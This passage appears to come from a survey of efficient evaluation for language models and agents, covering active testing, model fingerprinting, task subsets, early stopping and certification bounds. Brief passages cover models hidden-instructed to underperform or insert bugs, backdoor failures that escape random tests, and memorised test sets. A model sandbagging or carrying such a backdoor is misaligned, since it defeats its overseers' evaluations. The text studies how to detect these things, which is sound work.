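Choosing items by disagreement alone was much less reliable. One of the other methods labelled the items on which the candidates disagreed most and compared their plain accuracy on those items. It did worse than random sampling on 14 of the 26 tasks. When Kay and colleagues used the same selection rule within CODA, it worked well and sometimes beat information gain. This suggests much of CODA's advantage comes from its model of the candidates' errors.

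That model can also be wrong. On two tasks where most items belong to one category, CODA assumed the categories were more balanced than they were, and its total shortfall was 2.3 and 6.1 times as large as random sampling's. In the worse case, it ended up choosing a model that gave the same answer every time.

### Choosing which capabilities to test

Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE), the method that Afkanpour and colleagues used to map 78 mathematical capabilities, needs no earlier models. Its Gaussian process in effect represents every smooth pattern of scores that fits the results so far. A capability's score is uncertain when these patterns give different values for it.

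Afkanpour and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the next capability to test. The first picks the capability with the most uncertain score, and the second picks the one whose result should most reduce the uncertainty about all the rest. They tried both on o3-mini's scores, holding back half of the capabilities to check the predictions. The second rule reduced the stated uncertainty faster, but prediction errors fell at a similar rate under both. The experiment didn't compare either rule with choosing capabilities at random, so it doesn't measure how much testing ACE saves.

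The tasks were mostly sound. Afkanpour and colleagues checked 180 of them by hand and found one error among the 159 that had passed the automatic check. However, many tasks within a capability were similar, so a good score may reflect a narrower skill than the capability's name suggests.

### Questions that tell models apart

Disagreement can also reveal which model is behind an online service. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 language models to answer everyday questions, such as "Name a sound", in one word. He recorded how often each model gave each answer, then attributed new answers to the model most likely to have given them. With forty answers, this method identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

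Most models give the same popular answers, so some questions distinguish them better than others. Parikh selected questions one at a time, adding whichever most raised the probability of the correct model, and checked the result on separate answers.

| Questions, each asked twice | Correct with random questions | Correct with selected questions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.8% | 62.0% | 23.2 |
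| 10 | 67.5% | 81.1% | 13.6 |
| 15 | 80.6% | 90.7% | 10.1 |
| 20 | 87.9% | 95.8% | 7.9 |
| 25 | 92.7% | 97.1% | 4.4 |

Ten selected questions did about as well as 15 random ones. The set is fixed beforehand, although the same probabilities could be used to choose each question based on earlier answers. When Parikh repeated the selection on the other half of the data, only four of the first ten questions were the same. He expects the advantage to be smaller for models outside the 94.

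A buyer who confirms that a service runs a known model can look up that model's benchmark results instead of doing some capability tests. Parikh checked 96 services for $7.20 in total, and 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One that claimed to be Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4. However, the method always names one of the 94 models, so it would misidentify any model outside that set. It also identifies only the language model, while an agent's scaffold can change what the agent can do. Even a one-line instruction placed before the questions lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

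Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, ask more broadly whether a model has a certain property, such as having been trained on sensitive data. Many queries reveal nothing about this. Let ρ be the probability that a random query is one of these useless ones. If the models differ in only one relevant way and the evaluator has enough reference models, the chance that m queries leave even the best classifier no better than guessing is at most ρ^m. It takes 14 queries to bring this bound below 5% when 80% of queries are useless, but only two when 20% are.

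Helm and colleagues tested the idea on 100 versions of a small Qwen model, half of them trained on data that included politics. Questions about politics separated the two groups better than unrelated questions at every test length. They can also find useful queries without knowing the topic, by measuring how far apart the models' responses are and keeping the queries that contribute most to the main differences. This second method probably works best when the models are otherwise similar, as these were. In a more varied group, the main differences may be unrelated to the property of interest.

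In *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) instead questioned a model about an answer it had just given. The probabilities of its replies predicted whether the answer was correct. They also distinguished a normal model from one with hidden instructions to answer wrongly or to put bugs into code. On an ordinary capability test, a model with such instructions might simply look weak.

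### When a new model fails where earlier models agreed

Items on which all models agree don't matter for ranking those same models, but skipping them is risky when the tested model is new.

Suppose every earlier agent passed the same 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, so an evaluator skips them and assumes a new agent would pass them too. But the new agent's scaffold has a fault that makes it fail whenever a file name contains a space, as in six of the skipped tasks. The evaluator therefore overestimates its score by six points. A model trained on earlier agents' results is unlikely to predict these failures, because none of those agents had the fault. If the new agent might fail any single task, the disagreement coefficient is large, and the evaluator can't safely skip any task.

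Weighting corrects the estimate only on average. In the example with 80 easy and 20 hard tasks, suppose the evaluator expects the agent to pass the easy ones and so tests only two of them, along with 18 hard ones. If the agent would fail four of the 80 easy tasks, its true score is 86%. About nine times in ten, it passes both of the easy tasks tested, and the estimate is around 90%. Otherwise it usually fails one of the two, which counts as 40 failures, and the estimate drops to around 50%. The estimates average 86%, but no single run of the test produces that figure.

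New models can also be much better than the earlier ones. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this case by using the weaker half of their models to select questions and then ranking the strongest 30%. DISCO's rank correlation was 0.892, versus 0.874 for plain accuracy on random questions. This was a lead of 1.8 points, compared with 7.1 when they split the models by date. They consider such a large gap in ability unrealistic because new models usually overlap with older ones. That assumption is reasonable for a developer testing saved versions of a model, but less so for someone testing a system that is far ahead of everything in the reference set. Ling and colleagues think random sampling may keep up with methods that rely on earlier results when performance jumps sharply.

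Pass/fail results make this problem worse. DISCO compares models' answers, so it can keep a question that every earlier model got wrong if their wrong answers differed. If the evaluator knows only that every earlier agent failed a task, the agents seem to agree and the task looks useless, even though it may show what a stronger agent can do.

The choice of reference models also matters, because near-copies of each other will agree for reasons that don't apply to a new model. Rubinstein and colleagues got better results when they measured disagreement among a random 100 of their earlier models than among all of them, perhaps because the full set contained many similar models. Berrada and colleagues found that a small Gemma model was a good surrogate for testing Llama models, which they attribute partly to the difference in model family.

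Adding randomly chosen tasks, the same precaution as for adaptive tests, uses up much of the saving here. A 95% chance of catching at least one of the six failures caused by the file names requires running 23 of the 60 skipped tasks.

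## Cutting agent benchmarks to fixed subsets of tasks

An evaluator can also choose a smaller list of tasks once and give it to every agent. All the tasks can then run at the same time, anyone can repeat the test, and a misleading early result can't affect which tasks are chosen later. If the list is unusually hard, it lowers every agent's score, so much of the error cancels out when the evaluator compares two agents.

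Researchers first built such subsets for language models that answer single questions. TinyBenchmarks, from 2024, fits an IRT model to earlier models' answers, groups questions with similar properties and keeps one from each group. To estimate a new model's full score, it combines the new model's answers to those questions, weighted by group size, with the IRT model's predictions for the rest. MetaBench, from 2025, divides the range of earlier models' abilities into bands and keeps the question with the highest Fisher information in each band. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao note in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) that MetaBench needs results from many models to work well. The comparison of TinyBenchmarks with ATLAS showed that a fixed list can compete with an adaptive test at predicting accuracy.

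### Random samples are hard to beat

A random sample of tasks needs no earlier results, so a more complicated way of choosing a subset is worth the trouble only if it is more accurate. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Each method estimated a new model's full score from 50 items. In one test, the new models were a random quarter of all the models. In the other, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and estimated the scores of the strongest 30%, much as an evaluator of a frontier model would have to. The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

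| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample, average corrected by predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the new models resembled the earlier ones, regression on a random sample did better than TinyBenchmarks. Searching through 10,000 samples for the best one reduced the error by only another 0.2 points. As with DISCO, most of the benefit came from the predictor rather than the choice of questions.

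For stronger models, regression's error was about three times as large as the plain average's. The regression was fitted to the relationship between weaker models' results on 50 items and their full scores, and that relationship didn't hold for stronger models. Increasing the subset to 200 items cut the plain average's error to 2.0 points but barely helped regression, which was still off by 11.1.

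The method in the last row uses predictions more cautiously. Suppose a model passes 60% of a random sample of 50 items out of 500. A predictor based on earlier models' results gives it a pass rate of 58% on the sampled items and 63% on the others, which suggests the sample was rather hard. The evaluator therefore raises the estimate by the five-point difference times 0.9, the share of items left untested, and gets 64.5%. As in prediction-powered active testing, poor predictions don't bias the estimate. With stronger models, the method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though its average advantage fell from 13% with 50 items to 2% with 200.

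Zhang and colleagues write that no method beats a random sample twice as large. Their averaged results support this for stronger models, where the plain average of 100 items had an error of 3.1 points, but not for similar models, where regression on 50 items had a smaller error (2.9 points) than the plain average of 100 (3.3).

Those benchmarks consisted of single questions and images, but *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes ten agent benchmarks. With 20% of the tasks, the average error was 3.65 points for random sampling, 3.80 for TinyBenchmarks, and 3.14 for the paper's own method, BestRand. BestRand runs a few cheap "probe" models on a pool of tasks, draws many random subsets from the pool, and keeps the one on which the probe models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. A plain random sample would need about 25% of the tasks to match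 BestRand's accuracy, so BestRand is worthwhile only if the probe runs cost less than running those extra tasks.

Their theory also explains why a random subset occasionally gives badly wrong scores for every agent at once. Agents built on similar models tend to fail the same tasks, so a subset with too many hard ones lowers all their scores. Testing more agents on it doesn't average out this error. However, the shared error makes comparisons between agents more precise. Suppose two agents each pass half of 500 tasks, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. On 100 random tasks, each score has a standard error of 4.5 points. If both agents attempt the same 100 tasks, the difference between their scores also has a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 6.3 if they attempt separate samples.

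Random sampling also lets an evaluator calculate the likely error, which is much harder for a hand-picked list. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows the danger of treating a non-random sample as random, using user ratings of chatbot answers. When the sample contained rejected answers at about twice the normal rate, the bias remained however large the sample became, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

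### Keeping tasks that some agents pass and others fail

An evaluator who only needs to rank agents can choose tasks with a simple filter on past results. Ndzomga's filter keeps every task that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail have little Fisher information. He tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had results from 101 agents with 23 scaffolds, and on seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard had grown since its publication and had results from 13 to 38 agents on each of the seven.

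The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks from seven of the eight benchmarks. The table shows the rank correlation with the full benchmark, averaged over several ways of holding out agents. The random subsets had the same number of tasks as the filtered ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Filter | Random, average | Random, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
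| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

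The filter was clearly better than the average random subset on τ-bench, Mind2Web and CORE-Bench, but made almost no difference on the first four benchmarks. Ndzomga considers random selection unusable because of its worst results, but each of those is the worst of hundreds of draws, and most random subsets did much better.

Every correlation in the table is partly due to overlap, since the kept tasks also count towards the full score. Even if agents' results on different tasks were unrelated, scores on half the tasks would correlate at about 0.7 with scores on the full benchmark.

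The filter fails on SciCode, where most tasks were too hard for most agents and only four fell within the band. Four pass/fail tasks allow only five scores, so many of the 24 agents must tie. Ndzomga left SciCode out of the main results. If fewer than 10% of tasks are in the band, he recommends widening it to 25–75% and then to 15–85%.

Leaving out the hardest tasks seems to matter more than choosing the middle ones. Across the experiments, keeping only the easiest tasks gave an average correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.91 for the middle ones and 0.64 for the hardest. On four benchmarks, the easiest and middle tasks were nearly the same set, because most of the remaining tasks were very hard.

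The subsets predicted scores much less reliably than rankings. The next table gives the rank correlation and R². R² is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when their squared errors add up to the same total as those from guessing the average score for every agent. For each benchmark, Ndzomga took the best result from any selection method, so an evaluator who has to pick a method beforehand should expect somewhat lower values.

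| Agents whose results the method had to predict | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, same scaffold as the earlier agents | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| One agent, any scaffold | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Agents with a new scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Agents added later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

A change of scaffold can make score predictions wrong without changing the rankings. If a new scaffold adds eight points to every agent's score, the order stays the same but every prediction is eight points too low. The order changes only if the scaffold helps some models enough to overtake others. Ndzomga suspects this is uncommon, because a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one.

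The new scaffold may not explain the whole drop in R² from 0.90 to 0.65. R² was even lower for a random fifth of the agents, even though nothing had changed systematically. Holding out more agents leaves fewer to learn from, and a fifth of 13 agents is only two or three, which makes R² unstable. On Mind2Web, though, R² was negative for agents with a new scaffold while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. The survey by Ling and colleagues recommends using the same scaffold, prompts and grading in the full and shortened evaluations, so that an effect of the scaffold doesn't look like an effect of the subset.

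For agents with a new scaffold, the best subsets put about nine in ten pairs of agents in the right order. The pairs they get wrong are probably mostly agents with similar scores, such as two versions of the same agent. The filter would therefore be less useful to a developer deciding whether a small change helped than to someone maintaining a leaderboard.

The filter also needs a few agents to run the full benchmark first. Ndzomga puts the minimum at five to ten and recommends about 15 for stable results. With ten agents, the estimated pass rates are still rough, and a task that 80% of agents can solve has about a one-in-three chance of falling in the 30–70% band.

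### Choosing tasks without past results

A new benchmark has no past results to filter tasks by. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen strategies that don't need past results, including random sampling, on ten agent benchmarks. They used published results to check how well each strategy would have estimated the agents' scores and how many failures it would have found.

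They recommend estimating scores with Category Partition, a strategy adapted from software testing. It sorts tasks into categories by features such as the code repository, the length of the description and whether the description includes an error message. It then cycles through the categories, taking the longest remaining task from each.

The headline example is GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified. Category Partition selected 100 of the 500 tasks, which reduced the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a score 0.8 percentage points off the full result. The agent passes 73% of the full benchmark, so its score on a random sample of 100 tasks would have a standard error of about 4 points, and about one such sample in five would come at least as close as Category Partition. Running 100 random tasks would also cost about $45, so the saving isn't evidence for the strategy either.

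The median errors across agents are more informative. The table gives them in percentage points for subsets with 20% of the tasks. Adaptive Random, the third strategy shown, represents each task description as a point and picks each new task as far as possible from those already chosen.

| Benchmark | Random | Category Partition | Adaptive Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
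| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 10.6 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| USACO | 4.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| τ-bench Airline | 10.8 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 9.3 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| GAIA | 5.9 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Online Mind2Web | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Average | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.8 |

Category Partition had the lowest error of all fourteen strategies on five of the ten benchmarks, and it beat random sampling on seven. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the agents on a benchmark attempt the same subset. Their errors tend to rise and fall together, so the median for each benchmark provides little more information than a single draw. The random figures are averages over 100 draws, and a few bad draws raise the average enough that a single random subset beats it more than half the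 time. Ten random subsets, one for each benchmark, would beat the random averages on seven or more benchmarks about a third of the time.

Asgari and colleagues report that Category Partition's advantage is statistically significant. But their test treats 298 agent-benchmark combinations as independent, even though agents on the same benchmark share a subset of tasks. A third of the combinations come from Terminal-Bench, where Category Partition did well.

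Category Partition may also choose unrepresentative tasks. It divides SWE-bench Verified into 89 categories, and the five largest contain 35% of the tasks. A 100-task subset includes only one or two tasks from each category, so those five supply at most 10% of it. Asgari and colleagues don't weight the results by category size to correct for this. On USACO, the strategy selected tasks that were much too hard, possibly because it takes long ones first. Adaptive Random seems safer, as it was never more than 0.3 points worse than random sampling. But its average advantage is small, and running about a fifth more random tasks would achieve much the same.

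The historical filter did badly at this job. Asgari and colleagues adapted it to choose the tasks whose pass rates among other agents were closest to 50%, and its median error on SWE-bench Verified was 12.6 points. Most agents pass well over half of that benchmark, so their raw scores on such tasks are bound to be too low. The selected tasks also cost more, at $63 for 100 compared with $45 for 100 random ones. Ndzomga estimated the filter's savings by assuming that cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks, which would be too optimistic here.

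The best strategy for finding failures was to ask a language model which tasks looked hardest. Before any agent ran, Claude Sonnet 5 rated five aspects of each task's difficulty, such as how much code would have to change and how hard it would be to find the right place. On SWE-bench Verified, the 100 hardest-looking tasks revealed a median of 53 failures, compared with 27 for random tasks, but using them to estimate the agents' scores gave an error of 26 points. The strategy also found more failures than random sampling on the other nine benchmarks.

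Choosing hard tasks saves runs, but little or no money. The 100 hard tasks cost $80, or about $1.51 per failure, compared with $1.64 for random tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, random tasks were cheaper, at $1.95 per failure compared with $2.35 for hard tasks. The ratings for SWE-bench Verified cost another $8, although an evaluator can reuse them for every agent. Asgari and colleagues also count failures rather than distinct faults, so 53 failures with the same cause would count for more than 27 with different causes.

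### Stopping runs early instead of dropping tasks

Cutting the number of tasks doesn't make the remaining runs cheaper. Shi and colleagues' EarlyEval system keeps every task but stops a run once the result seems clear. In one of their examples, an agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and then tested it for another 22 steps.

After each step of an agent's run, EarlyEval uses two classifiers to estimate the probability that the run will succeed and the probability that it will fail. The classifiers use the text of the agent's actions and signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the time since the last edit. If the benchmark has a reference solution, they also use how closely the agent's work matches it. When either probability passes a threshold, EarlyEval ends the run and records the predicted result.

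Shi and colleagues trained the classifiers on more than 21,000 recorded runs and tested them on agents left out of the training data. The table shows the settings they recommend. The last column gives the average change in an agent's score, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What was new about the agent | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
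| SWE-bench Verified | Model | 95% | 26% | 33% | 1.1 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | Model | 90% | 23% | 44% | 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Model | 90% | 25% | 43% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | Scaffold | 85% | 18% | 29% | 2.0 |

Token savings are larger than step savings because late steps resend the longest histories. The agents' ranking barely changed, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

EarlyEval, too, works less well with a new scaffold. At the same 90% threshold, it saved 25% of steps on Terminal-Bench when the model was new but only 7% when the scaffold was new. Shi and colleagues explain that the scaffold sets the order and rhythm of an agent's actions, which the classifiers rely on. They recovered some of the savings by lowering the threshold to 85%, but they chose the thresholds after seeing how much the scores changed, whereas an evaluator with an unfamiliar scaffold would have to guess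 which threshold to use.

EarlyEval also seems to put the best agents at a disadvantage. In all four tests, the three strongest agents lost more points than the average agent. On Terminal-Bench with new models, they lost 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.0 for all 37 agents. Strong agents may recover from situations in which earlier agents usually failed, and EarlyEval would stop them before they could. An evaluator could save more by combining early stopping with a smaller set of tasks, but the errors of the two methods could add up.

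### Too few agents for item response theory

Asgari and colleagues used ten benchmarks that each have results from only 12 to 101 agents, whereas ATLAS calibrated its questions on thousands of language models.

SWE-Bench Pro has 607 tasks and 12 agents. The two-parameter IRT model has a difficulty and a discrimination for every task, so there are 1,214 values to estimate from 7,284 pass/fail results, or six results per value. Many of those results also provide little information. If each agent has a 90% chance of solving a task, all 12 will solve it 28% of the time. When they all solve it, the results show that the task is easy but not how easy, and they provide no information about its discrimination.

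Many agents also share a model or a scaffold, so their results aren't fully independent. Most of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results are also noisy because they come from single runs. *PACE* (2026), which predicts agents' benchmark scores from cheaper tests, warns that a regression overfits if it treats noisy scores as exact, so it trains on many resampled versions of each benchmark.

Methods that estimate fewer values can work with less data. Ndzomga's filter uses only each task's pass rate. It ranked agents more reliably than a greedy search for the most predictive tasks, which tended to overfit. Bowyer and colleagues choose questions that predict the full score without duplicating one another, then apply a regression that also takes pairs of questions into account. With results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, this predicted scores on question-answering benchmarks better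 than TinyBenchmarks did, though it struggled when it had results from very few models. Some agent benchmarks could collect results from 30 agents, but Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that any such regression could fail on an agent much stronger than the earlier ones.

### When agents outgrow the tasks

A benchmark is saturated when its best agents score so close to 100% that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

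A subset chosen from past results can stop distinguishing between new agents well before the full benchmark does. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Nearly all earlier agents solved 30 of them, hardly any solved another 30, and the remaining 40 fall in Ndzomga's band, so the subset keeps only those 40. Two new agents solve everything outside the 30 hard tasks, but one solves 20 of the hard tasks and the other only 5. Their full scores are 90% and 75%, yet both get 100% on the subset. A random sample of 40 tasks would contain about 12 of the hard ones. The first agent would solve about eight of those and the second about two, so their scores would still differ.

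Ndzomga therefore advises rerunning the full benchmark after a jump in ability, which shows up as a sudden rise in pass rates on the selected tasks. In his three and a half months of Terminal-Bench data, progress was gradual enough for the rankings to hold. An evaluator could also include some tasks that no agent has solved in every subset, though these would be among the more expensive to run.

Once agents solve nearly everything in the full benchmark, no choice of tasks, fixed or adaptive, helps tell them apart. The standard error of random sampling shrinks, to only 1.3 points for 100 of 500 tasks at a true score of 98%, but so do the differences between agents. If one agent fails ten of the 500 tasks and another fails five different ones, even results from the full benchmark aren't enough to conclude that the second is better, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of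 the time by chance.

Records of successful runs may still be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* gave a language model pairs of transcripts in which different models had solved the same easy task, and asked it to compare their ability. These comparisons predicted how 16 new models would do on harder tasks, with a squared error 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline that used only scores. That baseline assigned every new model the average ability of models from the previous half-year, so assuming that new models are somewhat better might also have beaten it.

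The error rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science without the models' written reasoning, which many providers of closed models don't release. The method was also unreliable for new kinds of models. Comparisons calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025.

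## Certifying a capability from a finite number of tests

Certification has to cover tasks that nobody has run. Suppose a family contains 1,000 tasks and an agent fails at most one of them. Proving that it fails none takes all 1,000 tests, as with the delivery robot that fails in one unknown room. If the agent does fail one task, it takes 950 tests to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Adaptive testing doesn't reduce these numbers. As long as the agent keeps passing, an adaptive evaluator has no differing results to react to, so they could have written down the same list of tasks beforehand.

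The evaluator needs far fewer tests if they can accept a small failure rate. If a system failed 1% of tasks, 299 random tests would reveal at least one failure 95% of the time. So if the system passes all 299, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. This holds even for a family of a billion tasks. For a list of only 1,000, testing 258 different tasks chosen at random is enough.

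| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if the plan allows one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per run, 299 tests would cost about $550 and 2,995 would cost about $5,500. The calculation behind these test counts assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of those the agent will meet in use. It gives little information about an agent whose users look for tasks it fails.

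As Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, behavioural tests give no upper bound on an agent's ability unless the agent performs as well as it can.

### Many environments at once

An agent may fail much more often in some environments than in others, and a single failure rate would not show this. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) analyses how many tests it takes to estimate an agent's failure rate to within ε in each of m environments, where an environment is a probability distribution over tasks.

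If the m environments are unrelated, an evaluator with tolerance ε needs on the order of m/ε² tests, even with adaptive testing. For 20 environments and a tolerance of five percentage points, that is 8,000 tests, ignoring constant factors. The proof uses an example in which each environment contains one task, and an independent coin toss for each environment decides whether the agent fails that task with probability ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε. With n tests, at least one environment gets no more than n/m of them on average. Telling the two failure rates apart takes on the order of 1/ε² tests in that environment, and results from other environments don't help because the coin tosses are independent.

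Wu and colleagues add that finding only the failure rate in the worst environment is no easier. Their example doesn't quite prove this, because about half of its environments have the higher rate, so an evaluator could guess that rate without any tests. But the claim is true if at most one environment has the higher rate and the evaluator doesn't know which.

Far fewer tests are enough when environments share tasks. Suppose a company runs 252 online shops and customers make ten kinds of request. Each shop receives five of the ten kinds, in equal numbers, and every possible combination of five occurs once. The evaluator can test the agent on a random mixture of all ten kinds and use each result for every shop that receives that kind of request. For any one shop, half of the results get a weight of two and the rest get a weight of zero. Active testing uses the same kind of weighting to correct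 for its choice of tasks.

The number of tests this takes is on the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where δ is the accepted chance that any of the m estimates is off by more than ε. V measures how badly the environments overlap. To calculate it, the evaluator finds the average squared weight for each environment, takes the largest of these averages and subtracts one. V is the smallest value that any choice of test mixture can achieve. In the example the weights are 2 and 0 equally often, so the average square is 2 and V is 1. If no two shops had any requests in common, V would be m − 1, and sharing results would save nothing.

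For the 252 shops, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 7,400 shared tests are enough for all the estimates to be within five points, with 95% confidence. Testing each shop separately would take about 465,000. The evaluator can draw all 7,400 tests beforehand, so this reduction doesn't depend on adaptive testing either.

In the proof, the weights make the average correct for every environment, and 1 + V limits how much the weighted results vary. The logarithm comes from requiring all m estimates to be right at once. Because a few results may have very large weights, Wu and colleagues split the results into batches and use the median of the batch averages.

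Adaptive testing can't remove the logarithm. Wu and colleagues construct overlapping environments and m possible agents, each of which fails slightly more often in a different environment. Estimating all the failure rates accurately would therefore identify the agent being tested. Identifying it takes about log m bits of information, and each test result provides only on the order of ε² bits.

They also prove that the number of tests has to grow with V, but only if no environment gives some tasks vastly more weight than the tests do. They leave open whether the proof needs this particular condition, though it does need one of this kind. Suppose a million shops receive the same requests, except that 0.5% of each shop's requests are for a product that no other shop sells. Any test mixture must give at least one of these products a probability of a millionth or less, which makes 1 + V at least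 25. With more shops, V grows without limit. Yet an evaluator who ignores these products is off by at most half a percentage point.

### Rules that must hold without exception

Wu and colleagues prove that certifying claims such as "this agent always adds correctly" or "this agent never reveals a password" can take an exponential number of tests. An average failure rate isn't enough to establish such claims.

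Suppose each task is to add two 32-bit numbers. There are 2^64 pairs, about 18 quintillion. One agent adds every pair correctly. Another fails only on 1,001 consecutive pairs, starting at a random place in the list. The evaluator has one of these agents, with equal probability, and wants to report its number of failures to within 500.

Until the first failure, the evaluator's tests again form a fixed list. With 4.6 quadrillion tests, which would take 146 years at a million per second, the chance that the list includes any of the 1,001 faulty pairs is at most one in four. If it includes none, both agents give the same results, and any number the evaluator reports is off by more than 500 for one of the agents. The evaluator therefore fails at least three times in eight.

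An evaluator that runs at most 2^(n−2)/(2M + 1) tests on an agent with n-bit inputs can't count the agent's failures to within M with a success rate of two thirds. Assuming that the agent is a simple program doesn't help much, because the faulty agent needs only two extra comparisons to check whether the input lies between the start and end of the faulty stretch. Wu and colleagues prove the result for logic circuits whose size is proportional to n. They expect similar results for neural networks, which seems likely, since a network can also compare numbers.

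This is consistent with the calculation with 299 tests, because an agent that fails 1,001 of 18 quintillion tasks has a failure rate far below 1%. Nobody would notice those failures in ordinary use. The result matters when someone has planted the failures, for example as a backdoor that only a secret input triggers.

Certification becomes easy if the agents under consideration can't be almost perfect. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions. Suppose that an agent either makes no errors or errs whenever an odd number of certain unknown input bits are 1. Any such rule affects exactly half of all inputs, so a faulty agent would pass ten random tests less than once in a thousand attempts. It is hard to justify assuming that a real agent's errors follow such a rule, because nothing about how developers train language models rules out a small, isolated fault.

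### When the agent has already seen the test

Random tests also lose their value if the agent has memorised the answers. Language models train on much of the internet, so a public test set may be in their training data. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) works out what an evaluator can still learn from a model's outputs on such a test set.

Accurate evaluation is then possible only if a small number of inputs make up most of what the model will receive in use. Suppose two models give the same correct answers on the test set, but on all other inputs one is always right and the other always wrong. The evaluator can't tell them apart, so for at least one of them the estimated error rate is off by at least half the probability that an input in use falls outside the test set.

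Some real uses meet the condition. Talwar cites an analysis of Reddit posts in which 10,000 words account for nearly 93% of all word occurrences. If a text-to-speech system's errors depended only on the individual word, testing those 10,000 words would leave about 7% of its use unchecked. An evaluator who assumed the system gets half of the rest wrong would misjudge its overall error rate by at most about 3.5 percentage points. It wouldn't matter if the developer had trained on the same words, since those are the words people will ask the system to say.

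If k inputs make up nearly all of real use, the evaluator needs on the order of k/α² examples from real use to get within α of the true error rate. With tests the model hasn't seen, the evaluator would need only on the order of 1/α². The larger sample is needed because a model that has seen the examples could make its errors on inputs that happen to be rarer in the sample than in real use. But most of the examples would be repeats, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same input would have to answer only about k of them. The evaluator can use the rest to estimate how common each input is and how much of real use the common inputs cover. If they cover too little, the evaluator gets a wide range for the error rate instead of a wrong number.

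This is a worst-case result, and Talwar acknowledges that it assumes a very adversarial developer. Memorisation may also distort rankings less than scores. In earlier work he cites, image classifiers scored noticeably lower on new images than on an established benchmark, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

A few extra queries can help when the correct answers have a known structure. Suppose an agent should give the last three digits of 37 times any number from 0 to 999. The public test set includes the number 13, with the answer 481, which the agent may have memorised. The evaluator picks a random number r, say 305, and asks the agent about 318 and 305 instead. The correct answers are 766 and 285, and their difference is 481 again. This works because the correct function is linear, so that

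f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for every r, as long as one keeps only the last three digits. Since r is random, each of the two questions on its own is a random one, and the agent is unlikely to have memorised it. If the agent errs on 1% of all numbers, the difference is right at least 98% of the time. Repeating the check with several values of r and taking the most common result makes it more reliable still.

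Suppose the agent has memorised the test set and multiplies everything else by 38. It answers 481 when asked about 13, but the two indirect questions give 494, which reveals the memorisation. A simpler check would miss this because the agent's answers match the whole test set and look almost perfectly linear, even though they follow the wrong linear function.

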